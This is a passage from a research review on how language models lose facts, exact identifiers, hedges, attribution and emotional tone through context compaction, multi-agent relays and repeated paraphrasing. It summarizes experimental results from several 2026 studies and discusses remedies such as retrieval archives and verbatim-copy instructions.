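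When an agent's software compacts its history, the summary has to fit a limit, and new work keeps arriving. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with ten invented software projects. Each began with a conversation of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) between a programmer and an assistant. Each cycle summarized the context to a sixth of its length and then added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. Qwen2.5-7B then read the summary and the new work and answered questions about the first conversation, with 1,146 questions across the ten projects.

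The model answered 90.1% of questions correctly when given the full original conversation, 43.2% after one cycle, and 36.8% after three. It answered 11.8% correctly with no context.

| Subject of the question | No context | After three cycles | Full conversation | Share of the difference kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's general preferences | 31.8% | 62.0% | 91.1% | 51% |
| Mistakes that the assistant had corrected | 9.1% | 36.3% | 93.0% | 32% |
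| Facts about the project | 7.7% | 31.5% | 89.3% | 29% |

The last column corrects for lucky guesses by dividing the gain over having no context by the gain from the full conversation. General preferences still score higher, but by less than in the raw scores, because a model can guess many of them. A typical preference was that the assistant should change only the code it was asked to change, while a typical project fact was that the software limits each address to 100 requests per minute. Specific details survived less well than general rules, which is consistent with the early loss of percentages and quotes in the Riverside chains.

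As in those chains, most of the loss occurred in the first step. This result is hard to interpret because every test after a compaction also included 60,000 tokens of new conversation, so some facts may have been in the summary without the model finding them. Testing the model on the summary alone would have separated these facts from the ones the summary left out, but the researchers did not report such a test.

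Second, accuracy fell surprisingly little in later cycles, by only 6.4 points after the first. If each summary shrank all its material evenly to a sixth, a 60,000-token conversation would have fewer than 300 tokens left after three summaries. The summarizer may have shrunk the older material less, or the new conversations may have repeated it, since the researchers generated them from the latest summary. If the summary still named the project's database, the programmer and assistant would naturally keep mentioning it, so the fact would appear again in the text to be summarized next. Real work also repeats facts that people keep using, but not a detail that matters only once, at the end.

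Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, ran a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model read a long document in pieces, periodically replaced its notes with a summary, and at the end was asked for twelve facts spread through the document. Recall ranged from 0.33 to 0.56 depending on how often the model had summarized, and was lowest when it had summarized most often. Colaco and Lahjouji had predicted that errors would grow faster than the number of summaries. Instead, the model lost roughly half the facts at every frequency, which looks more like one large early loss followed by smaller ones. The experiment used only twelve facts and a very small model, so it cannot establish how errors grow with repeated summarizing.

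Neither experiment shows what happens when all the facts are equally important. Zahn and Chana (2026) tested this in *Facts as First-Class Objects* with 2,000 invented measurements of how strongly drugs bind to their targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. The researchers then asked it for 20 of the measurements. It gave eight correctly and replied that it did not have the information for the other twelve.

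The honest replies are encouraging, but 40% is hard to believe as an estimate for the whole list. The summary would have had to fit about 800 measurements into 3,000 characters, which leaves fewer than four characters for each combination of drug, target and value. The estimate also conflicts with the paper's comparison of four models, which tested milder compression.

| Length of the summary | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
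|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| One half | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| One fifth | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| One tenth | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| One twentieth | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Here Sonnet 4.5 answered no questions correctly from summaries longer than the one in the first test. Some scores rise as the summary gets shorter, which suggests that chance played a large part. The general pattern of near-total loss at a tenth of the length or less is more believable than any single figure.

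The row for half-length summaries is the most informative. A model could have kept half the measurements by copying half the list and deleting the rest. Opus kept more than that, presumably by packing them more tightly, and the other three kept far fewer, so the length limit cannot explain most of their losses. They probably described the measurements in general terms instead of listing them, which is what people usually expect from a summary. The Riverside ranking may not apply to other texts, since quantities lasted well there but were what disappeared from this list.

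### Why the first cut matters most

A limit on length forces the model to choose, and it has to choose before it knows what anyone will ask. Colaco and Lahjouji state the limit with a result from information theory called Fano's inequality:

$$P_e \geq \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 N}$$

Here $P_e$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $B$ is the size of the memory in bits, and $N$ is the number of possible answers. $H(Y \mid Q)$ is how uncertain the answer is, in bits, to someone who knows the question but has not read the memory. If the answer is one of 1,024 equally likely codes, its uncertainty is ten bits. With four bits of memory, the chance of error is then at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10, or 50%, whatever model writes or reads the summary.

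A summarizer given the question in advance can use all its space for the answer. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that a summarizer without the question needs as many extra bits as it takes to identify the question. That estimate is much too low for unrelated facts. Identifying one of twelve questions takes 3.6 bits, but a memory that can answer any of them must hold all twelve answers. For ten-bit codes like those above, that takes 120 bits instead of ten.

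Since the model cannot keep everything, it keeps the facts that seem important from the text itself. In a news story, those are usually who did what, where, and at what cost, because the remaining sentences would make no sense without them. The model can drop a poll result or a councilman's objection without leaving a visible gap. This selection is often reasonable for a general reader, but not for one who needed the missing detail.

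Once a step drops a poll from the text, the next step can't restore the result or mention that it is missing, because nothing in the text shows there was a poll. When the text consists almost entirely of main points, asking for the important parts removes little more.

### When a later stage never sees the question

Ao and colleagues, who use the same argument to derive limits on planning, report an extreme case. In their experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, accuracy on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions fell from 90.7% with a single agent to 22.5% with a pipeline of five agents, below the 25% expected from guessing.

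The design explains much of the fall. The first agent saw the question and the options, and was instructed to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was about and which fields of knowledge were relevant, without answering it. The second agent saw only those paragraphs and had to reason about the options. In the three-agent version, the third agent saw only the second agent's reasoning and picked a letter. No agent was instructed to pass on the question or to say which option had which letter.

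| Agents in the pipeline | Accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

Almost three quarters of the total fall happened at the first handoff. Ao and colleagues call these chains relays, but the agents were not passing on a message in full. The result is good evidence that a pipeline can fail badly when its first stage leaves out what the last stage needs, but it provides little evidence about how much a model loses when it tries to pass everything on.

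Their theory agrees that the number of stages is the wrong thing to count. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $M_0$ the original material and $M_L$ the message after $L$ handoffs. The information about the answer that the chain loses is then the sum of the losses at each handoff:

$$I(Y; M_0) - I(Y; M_L) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} I(Y; M_{\ell-1} \mid M_\ell)$$

Each term is the information the earlier message could still give someone who has read the later one. Ten careful handoffs can therefore lose less in total than one careless handoff.

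Ao and colleagues also replaced the paragraphs with four numbers, the first agent's estimates of how likely each option was to be correct. Accuracy after three stages was 75.2%, compared with 58.1% for the paragraphs on the 50 questions where they tested both formats. They conclude that a structured message preserves more of what matters for the decision. That may be true, but an agent that gives probabilities for the options has also in effect answered the question, which the prompt for the paragraphs forbade.

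Other work on pipelines has found similar results. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that handoffs in such systems reduce accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tested strict pipelines, in which each stage sees only the previous stage's output, on 120 arithmetic problems. When no error was deliberately introduced, a single direct call did better than the pipeline for three of four models, with no clear difference for the fourth. Introducing a single error at the first stage reduced the pipelines' accuracy to between 23% and 67% of its level without that error.

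### Going back to the original

The obvious remedy is to keep the original and let later steps look things up in it. In Colaco and Lahjouji's experiment, a second version of the agent stored every piece of the document in an archive and fetched the relevant piece to answer each question. Its recall stayed near 0.95 regardless of how often compaction occurred. They describe this as a comparison at equal budget, but the budgets are equal only in how much the model reads at one time, since the archive contains the whole document. The extra storage is usually worthwhile because disk space is far cheaper than space in a context window.

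Zahn and Chana stored each measurement in a database under a key made from the drug and the property measured. A small model turned each question into a key, the program fetched the matching record, and a larger model wrote the answer. Accuracy was 100% at every level of compression because the answers no longer depended on the summary. With 7,000 facts, a lookup cost about $0.002 per question, compared with $0.57 for putting the whole list in the prompt.

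The difficulty moves from remembering a fact to finding it. Zahn and Chana also tried ordinary retrieval, which picks the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It worked perfectly on up to 10,000 distinct measurements. On groups of documents that differed in little more than a year and a value, it put the right document first only 20% of the time, because their embeddings were nearly identical. Exact keys solved that problem, but when people worded a question unusually, the small model produced the wrong key in one case out of five.

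Looking things up also helps only if the source contains something the model does not already know. When Ao and colleagues gave a single agent access to Wikipedia for the multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell slightly, to 87.2%. On questions about 200 invented entities, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. Facts about a particular project or client are more like the invented entities, because no model has learned them in training.

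As a different remedy, Dennis and colleagues extracted facts from the conversations, generated many short practice dialogues about each fact, and trained the model on them overnight. The model then answered 80.4% of the questions with no context, compared with 36.8% after three compactions. Like the archive and the database, this method succeeded because the original was still available. The facts came from the full conversations, including the first one, and not from the summaries.

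An archive also needs something to prompt a search. When Zahn and Chana asked for a missing measurement, the model's reply indicated that it was missing, and a program could use such a reply to start a lookup. A model rewriting a report or continuing a task gets no such question, so if the summary no longer mentions the poll, nothing in the text prompts a search for it.

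## Names, codes and quantities that must be copied exactly

An identifier is a string that picks out one thing, such as an account number, a file path or a hash (a code computed from a file's contents). Most facts can survive a change of wording, as when "got a fine" becomes "had to pay a penalty". But if one digit of an account number changes, the payment fails or goes to a stranger. A code with one wrong character can do more harm than a missing code, because the reader has no reason to look up the right one.

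Readers can often repair other errors from context, but they can't tell from the rest of a work note whether a server uses port 8443 or 8343. Some identifiers, such as ISBNs, include a check digit, which can reveal that the number is wrong but not what it should have been.

When a text contains identifiers, the model also has to switch between rewording almost everything and copying a few characters exactly. Open summaries often drop exact values, which avoids this difficulty, but a relay has to keep them. Zahn and Chana count exact values among the first things lost in compression.

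### Twelve facts, five formats and six steps

Zeng tested relays with short work briefs about software migrations, technical incidents and logistics. Each contained twelve invented facts. A software brief, for example, named the people responsible and gave port numbers, a version number, a budget and a deadline. It also included a prohibition on rolling back the database schema. At each of six steps, a model reissued the whole message in one of five formats:

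- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim
- JSON, a data format with labelled fields, using six fixed keys such as "people" and "quantities"
- triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object
- key-value lines, with a separate label for each fact

The strong model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the weak one was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. After six steps, question-answering recall was at least 97.3% in every format with the strong model. With the weak model, it ranged from 61.2% for triples to 81.7% for prose with the verbatim instruction.

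Zeng also reports exact string match, which suits identifiers better, for the weak model and a partial repeat of the experiment with another strong model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

| Exact string match | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, step 1 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, step 6 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, step 1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, verbatim instruction | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| JSON, fixed keys | 99.9% | 100.0% | 84.2% | 80.0% |
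| Triples | 98.7% | 98.8% | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Free prose | 96.4% | 95.1% | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Key-value lines | 90.6% | 90.7% | 72.5% | 59.3% |

The low scores for key-value lines partly reflect harmless reformatting. With DeepSeek, question-answering recall for this format was 8.3 points above string match. With the weak model, string match was 3 to 5 points above question-answering recall in three formats, probably because string match also counted garbled facts.

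A relay can lose facts when it first converts the brief into the required format or when it later restates the converted message. With the strong models, nearly all the loss came at the first step, and only free prose kept losing facts after that. With the weak model, the timing depended on the format. JSON lost 20 points of question-answering recall at the first step and only 4.7 over the next five, while prose with the verbatim instruction lost about 4 points at the first step and 14.5 over the next five. If both trends continued, JSON would have the higher recall after nine or ten steps, but Zeng's chains stopped at six. The first-step losses may be overstated, because Zeng never tested how well the grader could read the original briefs.

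Extra analysis did not make the strong model less accurate. In a further test with 60 briefs, it had to work out which fact was most urgent before reissuing each message. The messages became 24 to 53% longer, but recall after six steps changed by no more than 1.8 points in any format, even allowing for the margin of error.

### Why a verbatim instruction and fixed keys help

With the verbatim instruction, DeepSeek's recall after six steps was perfect for all 100 briefs. Because there were only 100 chains, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

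The instruction hardly affected this model's question-answering recall, which was 99.8% in free prose on half of the briefs. It did more to preserve exact strings. In the repeat with MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 99.5% of the original strings survived six steps under the instruction, compared with 95.1% in free prose.

The likely reason is that a model restating a brief has to decide which parts it can reword. It can fairly change "$40,000" to "forty thousand dollars", but it has to copy a version number exactly. In free prose the model makes this decision again at every step, and the instruction makes the decision consistent. The prompt also told the model to convey every fact, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two requirements. The messages averaged 143 tokens, compared with 194 for JSON, and DeepSeek used about four times as many hidden reasoning tokens to write the JSON.

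Fixed keys seem to help a weak model because they give every fact a stable place. If a message has a field for quantities, the next step can fill in the same field, which is closer to copying a form than to writing a text. Of the facts that were correct after the first step, 94% were still correct after the sixth in JSON, compared with 74 to 85% in the other formats. Key-value lines, whose labels were not fixed in advance, lost about as much as JSON at the first step but three times as much afterwards. However, Zeng tested only one format with fixed keys, so the advantage could also come from JSON's nested structure or from how often the model saw JSON in training.

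### A wrong name lasts as long as the right one

Zeng also tested whether a relay corrects errors. The weak model ran 200 chains for three steps, and a program then replaced the name of the person in charge with a false one. In one brief, Felix Okafor became Hassan Petrov. Each chain continued for three more steps in two versions, one with the true name and one with the false. The comparison covers 164 chains, because the true name had already disappeared from the other 36 by step three.

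The false name was still in the final message in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The true name survived in 86 to 100% of the unaltered versions. These rates are high for a model that lost so many facts overall, but the test included only names that had already survived three steps, which were probably more durable than most.

The model could not detect the wrong name, since nothing else in the message contradicted it. Copying a message faithfully therefore preserves its errors too. When several agents pass on the same name, their agreement is no evidence that the name is right, because each may have copied it from the one before.

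The false name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts, although the results for free prose can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points. An error that conflicts with the rest of the message might behave differently. If one item in a budget changed but the total did not, a later model could correct the item or change the total to fit. Zeng did not test such errors.

### Copying a long string once

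The identifiers in Zeng's briefs were short, and the answer matching ignored capitalization. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with longer codes in *When Copying Is Hard*. They had three small models copy random sequences that looked like SSH keys, the long strings used to log in to servers. The models often failed even in a single step, with the key in the prompt.

| Share of keys copied exactly | Unmodified model | With CopyGen | After fine-tuning | With both |
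|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 74.8% | 56.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 96.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 42.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

In one failure, the model wrote "Ipv" where the key had "IPv" but copied the surrounding characters correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that most errors occurred where the model gave the correct token and its best alternative nearly equal weight. "IPv" is a common abbreviation in computing, so the model may have broken the key into familiar pieces and chosen a wrong piece.

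CopyGen, the proposed remedy, is a small network added to the unchanged model. When the output matches a stretch of the source, CopyGen proposes how much more to copy. It then checks the proposal token by token, adjusts close decisions, and accepts the text up to the first token that fails. This also helps with a second kind of error, in which the model stops too early or continues past the end of the passage.

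In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four large models (Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) on strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 once returned 79,984 characters.

People would find 300 b's easier to copy than a random string, but models seem to keep their place by searching the source for the last few characters they wrote and copying whatever comes next. A few characters are usually enough to identify one place in a random string, but in a run of b's they match everywhere, so the model can't tell how far it has got or when to stop.

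Guo and colleagues supported this explanation with a two-layer model that tracked each position directly, using its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. This combination of remainders repeats every 5,005 positions (5 × 7 × 11 × 13). They trained the model on strings of up to 2,000 characters. It copied random strings almost perfectly up to length 5,000, but at length 5,008 its accuracy was below 1%.

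The same weakness affects realistic data. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro lists of 200 to 500 simulated measurements and asked them to copy the numbers into a Python list. Many of the measurements came from regular waves, so the same sequences recurred. All three models made errors in a substantial share of the lists, and more often in longer ones.

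A single hash is easy for a large model to copy because it is short and looks random. Neither paper tested file paths, but a long list of paths that share most of their folders could be harder, because the same characters lead to several different endings.

### Copying over many steps

Even a small error rate matters for a long code in a long chain. If each character survives each step with probability $q$, independently of the others, a code of $n$ characters is intact after $t$ steps with probability

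$$q^{nt}$$

With $q = 0.999$, a hash of 64 characters survives one step 94% of the time and ten steps 53% of the time. For the hash to survive ten steps with 99% probability, the error rate would have to be about one in 64,000 characters.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they occur mainly at a few places that are hard to copy, a code without such places could survive indefinitely, while another breaks at the first paraphrase. The broken version may then be stable, since it contains a spelling the model already preferred, such as "Ipv".

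No published experiment appears to follow web addresses, file paths, hashes or citation keys through many rewrites of the text around them. The closest test is *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026), which placed 25 agents in a line and gave each an encrypted message that only one other agent could decrypt. Each agent had to send its string along the line and get the decrypted text back, which took about 25 handoffs on average. The strings were short groups of letters and digits.

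In one version, agents passed the string on in a field of a structured message, with an instruction to copy it exactly. Nine of the eleven models corrupted no strings, while Qwen3.5-4B corrupted 27 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B corrupted seven. Lost messages were a far bigger problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b corrupted nothing, but only 5% of its agents recovered their text, because an agent that received several requests at once handled one and dropped the others.

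In another version, the agents wrote to one another in their own words, which is closer to paraphrasing. With GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, 96% of agents recovered their text exactly, as checked by a program. Agents could retry after a failed check, so this figure doesn't measure how often a single pass succeeds. The result still shows that a capable model can carry a short code through many differently worded messages. However, these agents had little else to write about and no long document to rework.

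Editing long documents gives much worse results. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had models change real documents, then undo the change. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them. After 20 such calls, the recovered documents scored 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4.

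Most of the damage came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly altered it, which is more dangerous for an identifier. GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents, scoring 91.4% at about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% at about 10,000. Zeng's messages had fewer than 200 tokens.

These scores cover whole documents, so they don't show how many identifiers changed. Python code contains many exact names, yet 17 of the 19 models preserved it without loss, possibly because a program uses most of its names several times and a model can recover the right spelling from another line. A model can't recover an account number this way if the number occurs only once.

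### Gaps and checks

A visible gap may be safer than a plausible substitute, because it can prompt an agent to consult the source. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compared ways of shortening the history of a coding agent that used Kimi K2.7. Compared with having its full history, the agent reopened files 3.8 to 5.0 more times per task when old file contents were deleted, and 2.35 more times when they were summarized in the ordinary way. The paper attributes the difference to paraphrases that seemed complete enough to discourage checking. Some summaries may also have contained what the agent needed, so it had no reason to reopen the file.

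Software can check identifiers without judging meaning, which it can't do for other facts. A program can list the codes, names and amounts in a text before each step, search for them afterwards, and reject a rewrite that changes one. But the list has to come from the original. If the program compiled it from a later message, after Felix Okafor had become Hassan Petrov, it would protect the wrong name.

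## How doubt, attribution and disagreement change

Doubt is harder to track than an exact detail such as a port number, because many wordings express about the same degree of it. In one chain of paraphrases, the original statement about a chest X-ray was that there "could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs). Later in the chain they "may be present", and then they "are present", which keeps the finding but removes the doubt.

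### Measuring a shift in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call such a change certainty distortion. They write $c(x)$ for the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift from an original text $x_o$ to a model's rewrite $x_M$ is then

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

and the rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which $\delta$ is not zero. A positive $\delta$ is certainty inflation. A claim can be true and still inflated, if the author had less evidence for it than the new wording implies.

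Scoring each text separately and subtracting the scores worked badly, because many scores were close to the maximum. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore showed GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, both texts side by side, without identifying the original, and asked which one expressed its main finding more confidently. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the texts the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the two answers favoured different texts.

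129 people also compared 240 pairs of texts in this way. Their agreement was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, while one person's answers typically correlated with the average of the others at 0.34. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reader on this question.

It may report some shifts that don't exist. In an early test with 100 pairs that the researchers constructed to be equally certain, it marked nine rewrites as more certain and four as less certain.

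### How often one rewrite changes it

Belem and colleagues took 397 sentences that report scientific findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertainty. Five models paraphrased every sentence, rewrote the scientific findings for *The New York Times*, and simplified the X-ray findings for patients. The table gives the share of rewrites that expressed more or less certainty than the original.

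| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-rays, paraphrase | X-rays, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these shifts are slight. When only clear differences count, the rates for news fall to between 4% and 16%. The figures don't show that science is more prone to distortion than radiology, because the prompt for paraphrasing science, unlike the one for X-ray findings, told the models to avoid copying phrases from the original. This gave them more reason to replace a hedge.

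Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both radiology and science. GPT-5.4-nano raised it three times as often in radiology but showed almost no bias in science. Llama showed no bias in science and lowered certainty more often than it raised it in radiology. In a typical example of raised certainty, the original finding was that peer influence "appears to be" a factor in how doctors prescribe antibiotics, and Claude Haiku wrote that colleagues' opinions heavily influence the decision.

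The bias toward certainty could arise because the collection contains many hedged sentences, which have more room to become certain than plain statements do. To test this, the researchers ranked the sentences by certainty and compared the top and bottom quarters. In science, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the sentences in the bottom quarter, but lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50% of those in the top quarter.

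Shortening doesn't fully explain the bias either. Deleting "may" makes a sentence shorter and more confident, and shorter rewrites did tend to be more confident. But among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty about half the time. As a rough comparison, the same judge found a shift in certainty, up or down, in only 24% of published news sentences about the same findings.

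### Five paraphrases in a row

The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times in total, and compared every version with the original. In science, nearly all the change came at the first step, but in radiology the share of sentences that became more certain kept growing. For Claude Haiku, it rose from 20% after one step to 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed almost flat for every model.

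The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words, which gives a chain more chances to weaken them one at a time. This difference is partly due to how the researchers chose the sentences. The researchers also followed individual X-ray sentences through the chains of two models. Sentences that had become more certain than the original seldom went back, while those that had become less certain were more likely to switch.

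### Larger models and explicit instructions

In some model families, larger models distorted less. In the news task, the rate of distortion was 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 66.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 46.1%, slightly higher than that of the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano, but the direction of distortion was different. GPT-5.4 made findings more certain in 15.1% of cases and therefore less certain in 31%, about twice as often. With X-ray paraphrases, it nearly always shifted towards certainty. One model's bias in one task is therefore a poor guide to other models and tasks.

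Belem and colleagues then added instructions to the science prompts to preserve the meaning, avoid hallucinating, and preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these three instructions lowered the average rate of distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty brought upward and downward shifts roughly into balance. That balance helps when many claims are averaged, but it does little for a doctor who reads a single report.

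### Ten texts that end at the same level

Ghafouri and Ferrara report an apparently different pattern. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hedged ("remains speculative") to extreme ("mathematical fact"). They ran each text through 100 chains of 100 steps, with the same request for the important parts as in the Riverside experiment. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6.

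The three most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average, and the two most hedged gained 1.70. If all the texts end near 4.4, the assertive ones moved more because they started farther from it. Ghafouri and Ferrara instead interpret the difference as a stronger penalty for overconfidence than for hedging.

Readers can tell very little from the final tone about how sure the author was. Texts that started at the assertive end of the range finished at 4.54 on average, and those that started at the hedged end finished at 4.29. The exact level of 4.4 comes from one model, one prompt and one subject, so other chains may well settle at a different level.

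### How inflation and convergence fit together

In both studies, tentative texts often became more confident and confident texts often became less so. Each study's overall trend therefore depends partly on its starting texts.

The result also depends on how researchers measure the change. Belem and colleagues count shifts in each direction, while Ghafouri and Ferrara average scores, so the same chain could show inflation by one measure and moderation by the other. Suppose three texts start at 3, 4 and 9 on the assertiveness scale and all move to 4.4. Increases are twice as common as decreases, but the average has fallen from 5.3 to 4.4.

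The tasks also differ in what they let a model drop. A paraphrase of "X may cause Y" still has to state how X and Y are related, so dropping "may" leaves "X causes Y". A step that passes on only the important parts can also drop phrases like "it is an irrefutable fact", which add emphasis but no content, or even the whole claim. Many doubtful statements in the Riverside chains probably disappeared instead of becoming more certain, since claims there disappeared as fast as hedges.

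Convergence doesn't explain every change, because Claude Haiku and Gemini raised the certainty of about 20% of the science sentences that were already among the most confident. Scoring texts one at a time, as Ghafouri and Ferrara did, could easily miss such small changes. Running the sweetener texts through plain paraphrases and comparing them in pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the measure.

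### Proposed causes

Random sampling does not cause the inflation. Belem and colleagues found 9 to 20% more distortion at temperature 0 than with sampling, and most of the additional shifts were towards certainty. Mohamed and colleagues found that facts, in contrast, lasted longer at low temperature. The most probable wording may be a confident one, in which case sampling sometimes keeps a hedge by chance.

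To test whether models strengthen claims they agree with, Belem and colleagues asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific claim and compared the answers with the shifts in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, so belief alone does not explain the shifts. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models might overstate findings in summaries because they rate scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople and experts do. The weak correlation is only limited evidence against this, because the overstatement in that study is mainly about scope, as when a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general, and the belief test did not measure scope.

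Models may instead have learned the habits of particular kinds of writing. Given a text in which studies "provide evidence" for a treatment, Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen all began their news versions with researchers or scientists who "have discovered" it, while GPT-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence". Journalistic habits could explain these examples, but they can't explain inflated claims in plain paraphrases of X-ray findings.

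Another possible explanation is the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to produce answers that people prefer. Belem and colleagues cite work on question answering which found that models favoured confident language after such training, and that human raters tended to prefer answers without expressions of doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) also cites evidence that models tend to be helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. If the same raters also disliked wild overclaiming, this training could explain the sweetener results too. But none of the cited evidence concerns rewriting. A direct test would compare a model's paraphrases before and after the training.

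### Who said it

If a councilman who voted against the plan says "The timeline is unrealistic" and a paraphrase drops the attribution, his opinion reads as a fact about the project. In the Riverside chains, direct quotes disappeared sooner than people's names, so a text could still name a person after losing their quotes.

Translation weakens attribution by changing grammar. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines 600 BBC articles over 12 round trips of translation, with 17 combinations of languages, models and chain designs. Phrases that name who did something, like "by the council" in "approved by the council", disappeared disproportionately often. Active verbs became less common, and nouns made from verbs became more common. Such changes can turn "the council approved the plan" into "the approval of the plan", which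 leaves out who approved it.

The articles also lost hedges and gained two kinds of markers: factive markers, which present a claim as true ("she revealed that"), and evidential markers, which indicate how someone knows it. The paper suggests that tentative claims may therefore read as more certain. This is plausible, but counting hedges and markers tests it less directly than comparing whole sentences, because some evidential markers, such as "reportedly", weaken a claim.

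### Viewpoints and arguments

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested a text about data privacy with three viewpoints, each introduced by a phrase such as "one perspective emphasizes". After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three viewpoints remained. All the originals acknowledged that every choice involves trade-offs, but only 59% of the final texts did. The paraphrases increasingly presented the subject as a framework with pillars or key principles, often in numbered lists, but they took a side only slightly more than the original had. A reader might therefore learn which factors matter without learning that people disagree about them.

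The figure of 0.91 probably overstates the loss. A program counted a viewpoint as present only if at least two of its key words appeared, so it would have missed a viewpoint that survived in new words.

The researchers wrote four arguments for each of two other texts, one about housing and one about controversial campus speakers. Earlier research suggested that people would find two of the arguments in each text strong and two weak. After 100 steps, the strong arguments retained 25% of their key phrases and the weak ones 14%. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well. When each argument went through a chain alone, the strong ones had almost no advantage, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that weak arguments are at a disadvantage when they compete with others in the same text.

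There are three reasons to doubt this conclusion. The strong arguments came first and third in both texts, which may have helped them. The lists of key phrases also made it easier for some arguments to score. A bare mention of "neighborhood character" scores two out of eight because "character" is also on the list, while "environmental impact" probably scores nothing. And with only eight arguments, the difference in how much competition hurt strong and weak ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

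### Emotion

Chains made emotional texts calmer. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote posts announcing a new job at five levels of emotional intensity. On a scale from 1 to 7, the intensity of the most emotional post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 over 100 steps, and that of the flattest fell from 2.30 to 1.06.

Each post in a second set expressed one emotion. A model judged which of five emotions best described the resulting text. After the hundredth step, the model was asked in one more call to share the text with a human reader.

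| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 steps | After one more step for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

One extra step with a different instruction removed far more anxiety than a hundred steps with the old one, and most of the anxious posts became hopeful. The same extra step had restored almost none of the lost facts in the Riverside chains. But the judge had no "neutral" option, so it had to assign even a bland text about a new job to one of the five emotions. This may explain some of the shift to hope, including the 61% of disgusted posts that it classified as hopeful after 100 steps.

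### What readers notice

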